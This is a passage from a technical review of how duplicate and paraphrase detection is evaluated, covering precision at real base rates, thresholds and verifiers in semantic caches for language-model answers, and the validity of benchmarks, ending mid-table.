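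Merging makes false matches more harmful because a single one can join two whole groups. If a program wrongly links one question in a group of five to one in a group of six, the merged group contains 30 wrong pairs. De Meer Pardo and Braschler (2025) measured this effect in *TransClean*, using computer-generated company records with about ten candidates per record. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had a precision of 85.9% on the candidate pairs. After all the records connected by its matches were merged, only 0.02% of the implied pairs were correct. The precision of a stronger matching system fell only from 97.7% to 87.5%.

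De Meer Pardo and Braschler repair such groups by checking whether the model also matches the pairs that a merger implies. If the model matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, one of the links is probably wrong. With 10,000 manual labels, this method removed 96% of DistilBERT's false matches and raised precision to 94.7%, but it also removed 36% of the true matches.

### Measuring precision at the real base rate

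In recent test sets for matching records, the share of true matches still depends mainly on how the builders picked the pairs. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) uses two shop catalogues with 1,081 and 1,092 products, which form about 1.18 million pairs. About one pair in 1,100 is a match, but the test combines the matches with an equal number of random non-matching pairs. A model that found every match and accepted 1% of the non-matching pairs would have a precision of 99% on that test and 8.5% on all the catalogue pairs.

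*OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), by contrast, is skewed toward matches, which make up 76.9% of its 755,540 pairs of records. Human analysts judged the pairs after an index had removed those with no shared features. The test is realistic for a system that uses the same index, but precision measured on it doesn't carry over to a system that retrieves more candidates.

One remedy is to correct the precision after testing. *Sequence-based protein-protein interaction prediction and its applications in drug discovery* (2025), a review of another field where most pairs are negative, recommends imbalanced test sets and describes precision figures adjusted to different base rates. The formula at the start of this section makes this adjustment from the recall and the false positive rate. But the false positive rate has to be measured on the same kind of negatives that the system will meet in use. QQP's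 related questions would give too high a rate for random pairs and possibly too low a rate for the closest results of a search. The test set also has to be large, because showing with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below one in 5.6 million takes about 17 million negatives with no errors.

If the model is fast, a developer can measure precision directly. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) did this for the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. The program compares features such as drugs, dates and the patient's age rather than detecting paraphrases, but duplicates are similarly rare. The labelled data was unsuitable for measuring precision because five of the six reference sets contained only duplicates, and the way the team collected the sixth had biased it.

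Barrett and colleagues therefore fed random pairs of reports to each model until it had flagged 100 as duplicates, and a doctor checked those 100. They measured recall separately on the known duplicates.

| Model | Random pairs needed | Correct among 100 flagged | Pairs per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, drugs | 22.2 billion | 41 | about 380 million |
| New model, drugs | 20.5 billion | 54 | about 450 million |
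| New model, vaccines | 3.2 billion | 92 | about 400 million |

The new drug and vaccine models had nearly the same false positive rate, but precision was 54% for the drug model and 92% for the vaccine model. The vaccine model was more precise because it found 11 times as many duplicates per billion pairs. Even with a false positive rate of one in 450 million, almost half of the drug model's matches were wrong.

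With 100 checked pairs, the 54% estimate has a margin of error of about ten points. The method also needs a model fast enough to process billions of pairs, and this one compares about a billion per second on a single large machine. For a slow cross-encoder, it is more practical to use importance sampling or to sample the candidates from the first search.

Overall precision can still hide groups for which a model fails. Barrett and colleagues ran both drug models on every pair of reports from each of two African countries and checked 15 flagged pairs per model and country. The older model flagged 42,933 pairs in one country and 1,969 in the other, and none of the 30 they checked were duplicates. The new model flagged 409 and 137, and 19 of the 30 they checked were duplicates.

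## Thresholds and metrics in caches that reuse answers

A semantic cache searches a large store of queries for a match, accepts the best candidate only if its score passes a threshold, and then sends the saved answer to the user without anyone checking it. Its reliability therefore depends on the search, the threshold and the share of queries that have a usable match, as well as on how well the model judges pairs.

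### How a semantic cache works

A typical cache handles a new query in four steps:

1. A bi-encoder turns the query into a vector.
2. A fast search finds the stored query with the closest vector.
3. If the similarity is at or above the threshold, the cache returns the saved answer. This is a hit.
4. Otherwise the language model writes a new answer, and the cache stores it with the query. This is a miss.

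Some caches also run a reranker on the closest candidates before step 3.

The savings depend on how often people ask similar things. Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025), in *TweakLLM*, stored half of the queries from each of two public chatbot logs and looked up the other half. In the LMSYS log, 68% of the looked-up queries had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a stored query, compared with 40% in the WildChat log.

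Similar queries can need different answers. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription". A customer who wanted to pause but followed the instructions for cancelling could lose the subscription.

A miss costs one call to the language model, which the system would have made anyway without a cache. A wrong hit saves that call but misleads the user. Let c be the cost of a call, w the harm done by a wrong answer, and P the probability that the saved answer is right. If a fresh answer would be right, serving the saved one is worthwhile when (1 − P)w < c, or

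P > 1 − c/w

If the harm from one wrong answer equals the cost of 100 calls, the cache should serve only answers that are at least 99% likely to be right. Cheema and colleagues cite 99% as a typical precision requirement for production systems.

### One threshold for every query

Cheema and colleagues tested a standard cache on Quora's question pairs. They stored the first question of each pair, looked up the second, and had a cross-encoder rerank the candidates. At a threshold of 0.70, precision was about 90%. Raising the threshold to 0.97 brought precision to 97% with one of the two rerankers they tried, but recall fell to about 20%, meaning the cache missed about four out of five duplicates.

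Live traffic would probably be harder, because Quora's pairs are similar by design. QQP also has no label for most of the matches a cache can make, such as one between a query and a stored question from another pair.

Xin and Abouelseoud ran a more realistic test, in which the cache starts empty and receives queries one at a time. Their first dataset, LmArena, has 60,000 chatbot queries in groups of paraphrases written by GPT-4o-mini. Their second, SearchQueries, has 150,000 short queries from a search engine's logs. A hit counts as right if both queries are in the same group in the dataset. The last column of the table shows the share of hits that were wrong.

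| Dataset | Threshold | Hits, share of requests (%) | Wrong answers, share of requests (%) | Wrong answers, share of hits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LmArena | 0.80 | 99.7 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| LmArena | 0.97 | 72.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| LmArena | 0.99 | 36.1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| SearchQueries | 0.80 | 85.6 | 34.3 | 40.1 |
| SearchQueries | 0.97 | 28.1 | 4.7 | 16.6 |
| SearchQueries | 0.99 | 10.9 | 1.4 | 12.6 |

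With the loosest threshold, the cache gave a wrong answer to 11% of requests on one dataset and 34% on the other. At a threshold of 0.97, it served nearly three-quarters of the requests on LmArena but just over a quarter on SearchQueries, so a setting that works for one kind of traffic may not suit another. LmArena's very high hit rates are partly due to how it was built. The full dataset has about 64,000 queries in only 3,500 groups, which is probably much more repetition than most systems receive.

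On LmArena, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of hits without making them more accurate. That would be strange if the errors were real, since the most similar queries should be the safest to match.

Many of the errors were in the labels. Xin and Abouelseoud took 75 hits with a similarity of at least 0.97 that were labelled wrong but that a language model had classified as the same question. An annotator who saw neither the labels nor the model's classifications judged that 66 of the saved answers could be reused unchanged. One pair was "citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card". From these results, they estimate that 81% to 88% of the supposed errors at this level of similarity, depending on the dataset, were acceptable hits.

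The labels were less noisy between 0.80 and 0.97, where the annotator accepted 12% of the supposed errors on LmArena and 40% on SearchQueries, and rejected 4% and 12% of the supposedly correct hits. Applying all these rates to the loosest threshold lowers the estimated share of wrong answers from 11% to about 7% on LmArena, and from 34% to about 22% on SearchQueries. These estimates are rough because they rest on one annotator and only 50 labels per dataset in the lower range. Even so, a threshold of 0.80 is clearly too loose for SearchQueries.

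### Measuring hits instead of pairs

A developer must also choose a model to produce the similarity scores. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* that the usual measure, average precision on labelled pairs, leads developers to pick the wrong model. Four of the five researchers work at Redis, a database company that sells a semantic cache, and Baral, of New York University, did the work as an intern there.

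Their alternative uses two quantities. For N queries and a threshold τ, the cache hit ratio is the share of queries that the cache answers, rightly or wrongly:

CHR(τ) = hits / N

Precision is the share of cache hits that are valid. Each query in the test comes with one partner, and the pair is labelled as a match or a non-match. A hit is valid only if the pair is labelled as a match and the cache's top candidate is that partner.

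Baral and colleagues use the hit ratio instead of recall because a company can read it from its logs. To measure recall, someone would have to check, for every miss, whether any stored answer would have worked.

Lowering the threshold raises the hit ratio and usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against the hit ratio gives a curve, and the area under it is the P-CHR AUC:

P-CHR AUC = ∫₀¹ Precision(c) dc

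where c is the hit ratio. (This is a different quantity from the AUC in earlier sections.) They also define the operational retention rate, or ORR, as the P-CHR AUC divided by average precision. It is meant to show how much of a model's offline quality survives in a working cache.

### Why a perfect cache scores 0.81

Even a perfect cache can't have a P-CHR AUC of 1, because the curve runs to a hit ratio of 100% and some queries have no match to find. Let p be the share of queries with a match. As the threshold falls, a perfect cache first answers all of these queries, so its precision is 1 until the hit ratio reaches p. After that, every further hit is wrong. At a hit ratio of c, the valid hits are still a share p of all queries, so precision is p/c. The area is

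∫₀ᵖ 1 dc + ∫ₚ¹ (p/c) dc = p − p ln p = p(1 − ln p)

In the test set, the share of queries with a match, p, is about 0.45, so the highest possible score is 0.45 × (1 − ln 0.45) = 0.81. If only 10% of queries had a match, the highest possible score would be 0.10 × (1 − ln 0.10) = 0.33. A score of 0.30 would therefore be poor on the test set but close to perfect if only 10% of queries had a match.

Baral and colleagues call the difference between average precision and P-CHR AUC the operational gap. They treat 0.19 of it (1 − 0.81) as unavoidable and attribute the rest to where the model's scores fall relative to the threshold.

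### Results for 19 models

Baral and colleagues tested 9 retrievers (bi-encoders that run the first search) and 10 rerankers on 74,265 sentence pairs from QQP, PAWS, MRPC and other sources. They stored the second sentence of every pair and used the first as the query. Each retriever found the 50 closest stored sentences, and each reranker then chose the best of them.

The table shows selected results. The LangCache models are Redis's own. The figures for rerankers are averages over the nine retrievers. ColBERT compares the vectors of individual words instead of using one vector per sentence. "Yes-or-no" training pushes a model's score for each pair towards 0 or 1. "Contrastive" training teaches it to score the right match above other candidates.

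| Model | Average precision, labelled pairs | P-CHR AUC | ORR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever: LangCache-Embed-v3 | 0.833 | 0.445 | 0.534 |
| Retriever: BGE-base | 0.660 | 0.372 | 0.564 |
| Reranker: ColBERTv2.0 | 0.515 | 0.403 | 0.782 |
| Reranker: GTE-Reranker | 0.712 | 0.390 | 0.548 |
| Reranker: LangCache, contrastive, 1 million pairs | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.429 |
| Reranker: LangCache, contrastive, 40 million pairs | 0.804 | 0.330 | 0.410 |
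| Reranker: LangCache, yes-or-no, 1 million pairs | 0.816 | 0.290 | 0.356 |
| Reranker: LangCache, yes-or-no, 40 million pairs | 0.748 | 0.171 | 0.229 |

The two rerankers with yes-or-no training scored 0.816 and 0.748 on labelled pairs but only 0.290 and 0.171 in the cache, the two lowest results of all. The retrievers averaged 0.383 without a reranker, and only ColBERTv2.0 and GTE-Reranker beat that average, so most rerankers made the cache worse. No reranker improved on the best retriever when choosing from 50 candidates. The poor results include those of rerankers from the researchers' own company.

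The usual measure was less misleading for retrievers. The same three models, all from LangCache, came first, second and third on both measures. They had an advantage on this test because their training data came from some of the same sources as the test data.

Training on 38 times as many pairs didn't help with either method. Baral and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters, not the amount of data. However, the kind of data also changed, because the corpora they added for the larger version contained only matching pairs, many of them machine translations or text from language models. A model trained to give yes-or-no answers learned nothing from these pairs about new kinds of non-matching pairs. The result shows that adding more paraphrases of this kind doesn't help, but 38 times as many varied non-matching pairs might have helped.

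### Does the score measure threshold placement?

Baral and colleagues argue that the models performed poorly because yes-or-no training squeezes their scores together, so no threshold separates good hits from bad ones. In the worst model, all the scores for labelled pairs lay between 0 and 0.3.

Squeezing scores together can't by itself lower the P-CHR AUC. Suppose the top candidates for three queries score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If another model gives the same candidates 0.103, 0.102 and 0.101, the cache makes the same hits in the same order as the threshold falls, so the curve and its area stay the same. Baral and colleagues note this property, and the P-CHR AUC didn't change when they rescaled their four rerankers' scores with two standard methods.

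The metric therefore depends on which candidate comes first for each query and on how the queries rank by that candidate's score. It can show that a good threshold exists, but not where it is or whether a default such as 0.8 would work. When scores are squeezed into a narrow range, the developer has to find an unusual threshold, and small changes in it can have large effects, but the squeezing doesn't explain a P-CHR AUC of 0.171.

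A likelier explanation is that the two measures test different tasks. Average precision uses the score for the query and its labelled partner, while the P-CHR AUC depends on the highest-scoring of 50 candidates. A cross-encoder can be good at the first task and still give one of the other 49 candidates a higher score, just as BERT did well on labelled Quora pairs but badly on all pairs. The results for different numbers of candidates support this. All figures below use the best retriever.

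| P-CHR AUC | 2 candidates | 10 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever alone | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| GTE-Reranker | 0.447 | 0.428 | 0.422 |
| LangCache, contrastive, 1 million pairs | 0.440 | 0.408 | 0.392 |
| LangCache, yes-or-no, 1 million pairs | 0.435 | 0.382 | 0.337 |
| LangCache, yes-or-no, 40 million pairs | 0.375 | 0.284 | 0.232 |

With two candidates, three of the four rerankers are within 0.01 of the retriever. Every column uses the same models and scoring methods, so the extra candidates cause the losses in the columns to the right.

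Xin and Abouelseoud's results support the same conclusion. They applied the retention formula from an earlier version of the Redis paper to their own cache, in which the search selects one candidate before the second model scores it. The cache retained between 92% and 98% of its offline quality. Their test counts any stored query from the right group as correct, which probably also raised the figure.

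One change to the scores did help. Baral and colleagues divided each candidate's score by the total for its query, after exponentiating:

share of candidate i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s₅₀))

A best candidate that scores 3.0 gets a share of 0.95 if the only other candidate scores 0, but 0.52 if the other scores 2.9. Unlike a simple rescaling, converting scores to shares changes the order of the queries, because it lowers the score of any query where another candidate scores nearly as high as the best. The conversion raised the worst reranker's result from 0.171 to 0.267 and GTE-Reranker's from 0.390 to 0.446.

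ColBERT's scores already include this step, which Baral and colleagues believe accounts for its good results. As evidence, they report that ColBERTv2.0's score fell from 0.403 to 0.020 without it. That drop is implausibly large. By the same reasoning as for the ceiling, a score of 0.403 requires at least 13% of ColBERT's top candidates to be valid, and ordering those candidates at random would still give about 0.13. ColBERT's raw scores are large sums, so the function used to convert them may have rounded most of them to exactly 1.

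ORR is also flawed because it can be higher for random scores than for a perfect model. If the right partner always comes first but the scores are random, precision is 0.45 at every hit ratio, so average precision is also 0.45 and the ORR is 1. A perfect model has an ORR of only 0.81. ColBERTv2.0's ORR of 0.782 is high partly because its average precision is only 0.515, not far above the 0.45 of random scores. Baral and colleagues acknowledge that ORR is hard to interpret for such models but still recommend it for comparing caches with different shares of matches.

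### Only one stored answer counts as correct

The cache in this test held the second sentence of each of the 74,265 pairs, with repeats removed, and several of these sentences may suit the same query. If a reranker picks a good match from a different pair, the test counts it as an error. This applies even when the query's own pair is labelled a non-match and the reranker finds a true duplicate elsewhere in the cache. More than half of the test pairs come from QQP, where many questions appear in several pairs.

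Counting unlabelled matches as errors could penalise good models the most, as missing labels did in Mussmann and colleagues' test on QQP. It may also explain part of the decline with 50 candidates, since a larger pool contains more unlabelled matches, and part of the gain from dividing by the total. A query with several equally good stored answers is safe to serve in practice, but this test often counts serving it as an error, so the metric rewards a method that avoids serving such queries. Someone would have to label a sample of the supposed errors by hand to find out how much this affects the results.

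Some of the positive labels are also too loose for a cache. Baral and colleagues counted every pair from the SICK dataset as a match unless it was a contradiction, so the matches include pairs in which neither sentence follows from the other.

The test's builders also chose the 45% share of matches. Baral and colleagues acknowledge that live traffic may differ and that their P-CHR AUC values don't apply to caches with a different share. They cite earlier studies in which about a third of web searches and chatbot queries were repeats or near-repeats. At that rate, the ceiling would be about 0.70.

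Finally, the area gives equal weight to every hit ratio, including those at which most hits are wrong. A company that needs 99% precision will use only the far left of the curve, and the model with the largest area may not be the best there. For that company, the hit ratio at 99% precision is more useful than the area.

### Learning a threshold for each stored query

No single threshold suits every part of a cache, because similar queries are crowded together on some subjects and spread out on others. *QVCache* (2026) describes a cache for search results that divides the vector space into regions, learns a separate threshold for each, and keeps adjusting the thresholds as the pattern of queries changes.

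A system called vCache goes further and learns a threshold for each stored query. Xin and Abouelseoud, who copied its decision rule line by line from the published code, describe the procedure:

1. Each stored query starts with two artificial observations: a similarity of 0 with a wrong answer, and a similarity of 1 with a right one.
2. When a new query's closest match is this stored query, the cache at first treats it as a miss. It gets a fresh answer, checks whether the saved one would have been right, and records the result with the similarity.
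3. Once there are six observations, including the artificial ones, the cache fits a curve that estimates the probability of a right answer at each similarity.
4. From the curve and its uncertainty, the cache calculates how often it must still ask the language model to keep the expected error rate below a limit δ.
5. It then decides at random, with that probability, whether to ask the model or serve the saved answer.

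The procedure kept errors below the limit in every test, but it produced very few hits. The last column again gives wrong answers as a share of hits.

| Dataset | Limit δ (%) | Hits, share of requests (%) | Wrong answers, share of requests (%) | Wrong answers, share of hits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LmArena | 1 | 1.21 | 0.02 | about 2 |
| LmArena | 7 | 3.57 | 0.20 | about 6 |
| SearchQueries | 1 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 15 |
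| SearchQueries | 7 | 3.06 | 0.68 | 22 |
| Quora | 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | about 75 |
| Quora | 7 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 81 |

Hits are rare because the cache can't reuse a stored query's answer until that query has been the closest match for at least four later queries. Paraphrases of one question often match different stored copies of it, so few copies get enough matches.

The error rates look safe mainly because they are calculated over all requests, including those the cache didn't answer. A cache that answered 1% of requests, all wrongly, would still meet a 1% error limit. On Quora, about three-quarters or more of the hits were wrong according to the labels, though label noise may explain much of that. A user who receives a saved answer cares about the share of hits that are right, which a limit on errors across all requests doesn't control.

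The limit also depends on what counts as an error. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache of this type for AI agents and points out that δ limits disagreement with the language model, not mistakes. Between 62% and 92% of the cache's hits were wrong when compared with the known correct answers, mainly because the cache was repeating the model's bad answers rather than matching the wrong queries. The model was right only 8% to 38% of the time. Removing the allowance for uncertainty raised the hit rate to about 85%, but accuracy fell below the model's own, and the cache gave between 100 and 536 outdated answers per 10,000 queries.

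### Checking borderline hits

A cache can also use a second model to check doubtful matches. Xin and Abouelseoud tested a rule with two thresholds. The cache serves any match with a similarity of at least 0.97 and rejects any below a lower limit, which they varied from 0.80 to 0.95. For matches in between, a verifier model uses the new query and the saved answer to determine whether to serve that answer. Xin sells a verification service based on this method, but the results for the method are mixed.

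They compared each version with a single threshold that produced the same share of wrong answers. With a perfect verifier, which looked up the labels, the hit rate rose by up to 21 percentage points on LmArena, 28 on SearchQueries and 11 on Quora. Quora gained least because only about a third of its questions have a duplicate in the data.

The real verifier was a small cross-encoder trained to judge whether a web page is relevant to a search. Xin and Abouelseoud chose its threshold on the first half of the borderline queries and tested it on the second half, with six settings of the lower limit per dataset. On LmArena, the verifier raised the hit rate by 0.9 to 3.1 points. On SearchQueries, it was worse than a single threshold in five of the six settings and no better in the sixth. On Quora, it was worse in three settings and about equal in the other three.

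The SearchQueries result occurred because the similarity score the cache already had was a better signal than the verifier's score. Among borderline queries there, the 5% with the highest similarity had usable answers 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the 5% that the verifier scored highest. A verifier with twice as many layers and a larger one with broader training were hardly any better, with AUCs within 0.03 of the first model's.

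Training the verifier on borderline cases from the same traffic worked better. Xin and Abouelseoud trained it on the first 70% of these cases and tested it on the last 30%.

| Dataset | AUC before training | AUC after training | Largest gain in hit rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LmArena | 0.72 | 0.88 | 6.9 |
| SearchQueries | 0.60 | 0.71 | 2.3 |
| Quora | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.9 |

The trained verifier beat a single threshold in all 18 settings, but the gains in the last column are probably too high. They were measured on the second half of the borderline cases, while the training data covered the first 70%. As the two splits are described, about two-fifths of the cases used to measure the gains were also in the training data. Even with this overlap, the gains are a small part of what a perfect verifier would achieve. The AUCs are better evidence that the training helped, because they come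 from the last 30% of cases, which the verifier had not seen.

Label errors can also change the result of a comparison. With the original labels, sending matches between 0.97 and 0.99 to the untrained verifier appeared to raise its lead on LmArena to 5.2 points. After correcting the labels, Xin and Abouelseoud found a loss of 1.2 points and withdrew the claim. The verifier had seemed to prevent errors because it rejected acceptable answers that the original labels marked as wrong. Most of their other comparisons hardly changed, because both methods served the same mislabelled hits. The correction covered only similarities of 0.97 and above, so it provides little information about label noise in the borderline cases.

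A verifier doesn't slow the cache much. Each check took about 33 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but only borderline queries were checked, so the average delay was between 9 and 19 milliseconds per request.

A simple rule that needs less computation is to reject any match in which the main verbs differ, as with "pause" and "cancel". The rule can't separate "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio", which have the same verb. On LmArena, the verifier's AUC was 0.77 on pairs with matching verbs, compared with 0.86 on all the pairs whose verbs the software could identify. Pairs with matching verbs are harder, so the lower figure doesn't show that the rule and the verifier together make worse decisions than the verifier alone, though Xin and Abouelseoud regard it as evidence against the rule.

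### Rewriting the saved answer

TweakLLM, a system built by Cheema and colleagues, adapts saved answers instead of serving them unchanged. When the new query's similarity to a stored query is at least 0.7, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, adapts the saved answer using both queries. Otherwise GPT-4o writes a new answer. The small model costs about a twenty-fifth as much as GPT-4o per word of output. If it handled every query with a similarity above 0.8, costs would fall to 35% of the original on LMSYS and 61% on WildChat.

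In 175 survey responses, mostly from students, people were about as satisfied with the adapted answers as with GPT-4o's. When they saw both, they chose the adapted answer or a tie 274 times and GPT-4o's answer 213 times. A panel of three GPT-4o judges was less favourable, rating the adapted answer as equal or better in only 28% of LMSYS comparisons with a query similarity between 0.7 and 0.8, and in 48% of those above 0.9. The judges may have been biased towards text by their own model, but the difference between these percentages suggests that adapting an answer works less well when the queries differ more.

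Xin and Abouelseoud used a DeepSeek model to rewrite the answers that their trained verifier had rejected. The same model then judged 22% to 61% of the rewritten answers wrong, depending on the dataset. The rate was just as high when the original answer had been right and the verifier had rejected it by mistake. The judge compared each answer with an independently written one and sometimes counted harmless differences as errors, such as "0.5 kg" instead of "0.5-1". The experiment therefore doesn't give a good estimate of how often rewriting fails. It does suggest that a rewritten answer needs its own check, since without rewriting, a rejected match would have led to a fresh answer.

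### When live traffic changes

A threshold or verifier that works on last year's queries may not work on this year's. Xin and Abouelseoud tested this with customer-support messages that Amazon and Comcast answered on Twitter between 2014 and 2017. They had no labels, so they treated two questions as equivalent if the company sent nearly the same reply to both.

Training the verifier on earlier borderline cases raised its AUC on later ones from 0.67 to 0.72 for Amazon but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.68 for Comcast. The share of borderline matches with a usable answer stayed between 1% and 1.5% for Amazon, but for Comcast it rose from 1.0% in the training period to 5.2% in the test period. Xin and Abouelseoud blame this shift for the lower AUC for Comcast.

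The shift in the share of positives can't be the whole explanation, because AUC doesn't depend on that share. Either the standard for a usable match must also have changed, or the verifier must have learned something false in training. The second is quite likely, because only 1.0% of Comcast's 2,579 training cases, or about 26, were positive. Amazon's improvement is uncertain too, because its test period had only about 19 positives.

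A change in the share of usable matches is still a good reason to check a cache again, and it is easy to detect. Xin and Abouelseoud ran two standard statistical tests for such a change on the labels in time order. Both tests detected a change for Comcast a little over halfway through the test period, and neither detected one for Amazon. Using these tests on a live cache requires someone to keep labelling a sample of borderline matches, because hit rates and similarity scores don't show which answers were right.

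## Building and checking an evaluation for a particular use

A developer who regularly labels a sample of live matches already has data for building a test specific to one system. Such a test needs what psychologists call validity, which means that its scores support the conclusions people draw from them.

### Three kinds of validity

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) traces the usual scheme to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. The scheme has three parts, shown here with examples from paraphrase detection.

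| Kind of validity | What it requires | How a paraphrase benchmark can lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test items represent everything the test is supposed to cover | QQP has very few negatives with the same words in a different order |
| Criterion | Scores go up and down with an outcome outside the test | Models with higher scores don't make fewer wrong merges |
| Construct | The test measures the ability it is named after | A program that only counts how often questions occur gets 79.6% on QQP |

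The psychologist Samuel Messick later argued that construct validity includes the other two. For someone running a system, criterion validity matters most, especially whether a score predicts performance in deployment, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls predictive validity.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the narrower inference that machine-learning researchers usually rely on, from a model's benchmark score to its performance on new, randomly sampled data. A forum's questions are not a random sample from QQP, so a QQP score supports a claim about the forum only with further assumptions.

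### What benchmark builders usually check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark builders deal with validity. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences for papers introducing language-model benchmarks, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that qualified.

Of the papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from easily available data, and another 27% took some of them from it. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest can't tell whether a model's lead is due to chance. Just over half (53%) gave some evidence that the benchmark was valid. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately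 (0.52 on a scale like kappa).

Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of convenient data with a maths exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how the model handles larger numbers. QQP's "related questions" have a similar drawback because Quora added them to balance the dataset.

The review makes eight recommendations:

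1. Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out.
2. Keep other abilities, such as following a required output format, from affecting the score.
3. Sample items that represent the whole task.
4. If the items come from an older dataset, explain its limitations and compare the results.
5. Check whether models saw the items in training, and keep some items private.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
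7. Analyse the errors.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

A builder could follow all eight and still not know whether the scores predict anything outside the benchmark. Only 31% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting.

### Estimating what a benchmark measures

Researchers have also tried to test construct validity with statistics. Benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank models similarly, and they should agree less with benchmarks that measure other abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they did with each other. Many safety benchmarks with the same label agreed only weakly.

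How well two benchmarks agreed sometimes depended more on their format than on their subject. When Desai and colleagues used both to predict agreement, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a subject. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. Its questions include who is strong, Maria or John, when the text mentions only that both go to the gym. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through bias or poor reasoning. Similar rankings on QQP and MRPC would likewise be weak evidence that both measure understanding of meaning, because both use yes-or-no judgments on isolated pairs.

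Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis posted online in 2026, goes further and estimates the abilities behind the scores. It starts from a latent factor model, which psychologists use for intelligence and personality tests:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, L contains the weight of each ability in each test, and e is the error specific to each test. Kearns added the number of parameters in the language model, n, so that each ability depends on log n plus its own error. The data were the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice subtasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark.

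Without n, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared, and it tended to rise with model size. Kearns concludes that earlier researchers who found a "general ability" in language models had mostly measured model size, and that including n solves the problem. The second conclusion is doubtful because Kearns had also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for an S-shaped relationship with ability. With the transformed scores, the largest factor accounted for 41% of the shared variation with or without n, so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

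Kearns then hid one subtask at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the best existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 70% of the improvement came from a single subtask. All the subtasks came from one benchmark, so the experiment used scores to predict other scores of the same type. This method can be used to study what a group of tests have in common, but it can't show whether any of them predicts reliability in use.

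### Do benchmark scores predict use?

Answering that requires results for many models on both a benchmark and a practical task. *Just Rank* (Wang, Kuo and Li, 2022) reports such results for 67 sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors as bi-encoders do. The usual benchmarks for these models contain sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity, and a model does well if its similarity scores rise and fall with the ratings.

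These scores poorly predicted how the models ranked on other tasks. None of the eight similarity benchmarks had a correlation above 0.53 with any task, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. One of them, STR, correlated negatively with every task.

Their alternative is a ranking test called EvalRank. It takes the most similar quarter of the pairs from two of the benchmarks and checks how highly a model ranks each sentence's partner among about 25,000 sentences. The score is the average of 1/rank over all the pairs.

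This score correlated above 0.6 with seven of the eight tasks in the paper's results, and at 0.44 with the eighth. (The paper's text instead counts seven tasks and six strong correlations.) Changing the question mattered more than changing the data. Wang, Kuo and Li tried a version of EvalRank built only from STR on three tasks, and it had correlations of 0.64 to 0.83 with them, while STR's usual score correlated negatively with all three.

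The usual score on similarity benchmarks also rewards a model for putting unrelated pairs in the right order, which few applications need. Whitening, a mathematical adjustment that spreads the vectors more evenly, mostly improves the scores of such pairs. Among six models, BERT with whitening ranked first on a similarity benchmark but fifth on a test of sentiment in film reviews. A plain version of BERT ranked last on the similarity benchmark and first on the sentiment test.

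None of these eight tasks is a use of paraphrase detection, however. They include classifying sentiment, sorting questions by type and sorting citations by purpose. Wang, Kuo and Li left MRPC out of this experiment because it resembles the similarity benchmarks too closely. They included it in a separate test of word vectors, where EvalRank's correlation with MRPC accuracy was only 0.26 to 0.31. Models that only average word vectors may perform too poorly on MRPC for their ranking to mean much, but the paper provides no evidence that EvalRank predicts success at finding paraphrases.

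### Matching the metric to the task

In an earlier experiment, Reimers, Beyer and Gurevych (2016, *Task-Oriented Intrinsic Evaluation of Semantic Textual Similarity*) tested 14 similarity systems on three tasks closer to plagiarism checking and search. One task was to sort 95 short answers by how heavily they had copied Wikipedia. The other two used articles from the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, whose journalists had linked related stories. The systems had to decide whether two articles were related, and to find a related article in a larger set.

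Reimers and colleagues also scored the systems on a similarity benchmark in 16 ways and checked which scores predicted the order of the systems on each task. The usual score was the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely a system's similarities follow people's ratings along a straight line. Another was nDCG, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking. If mᵢ is the human rating of the pair that a system ranks in place i, then

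DCG = m₁ + m₂/log₂2 + m₃/log₂3 + …

and nDCG is this sum divided by the highest possible sum. For example, a system that puts three pairs in an order with ratings 5, 1 and 4 has a DCG of 5 + 1 + 2.5 = 8.5. The best order gives 5 + 4 + 0.6 = 9.6, so the nDCG is 0.89.

| Correlation with the order of systems on the task | Copied text | Related or not | Finding a related article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation on the benchmark | −0.33 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
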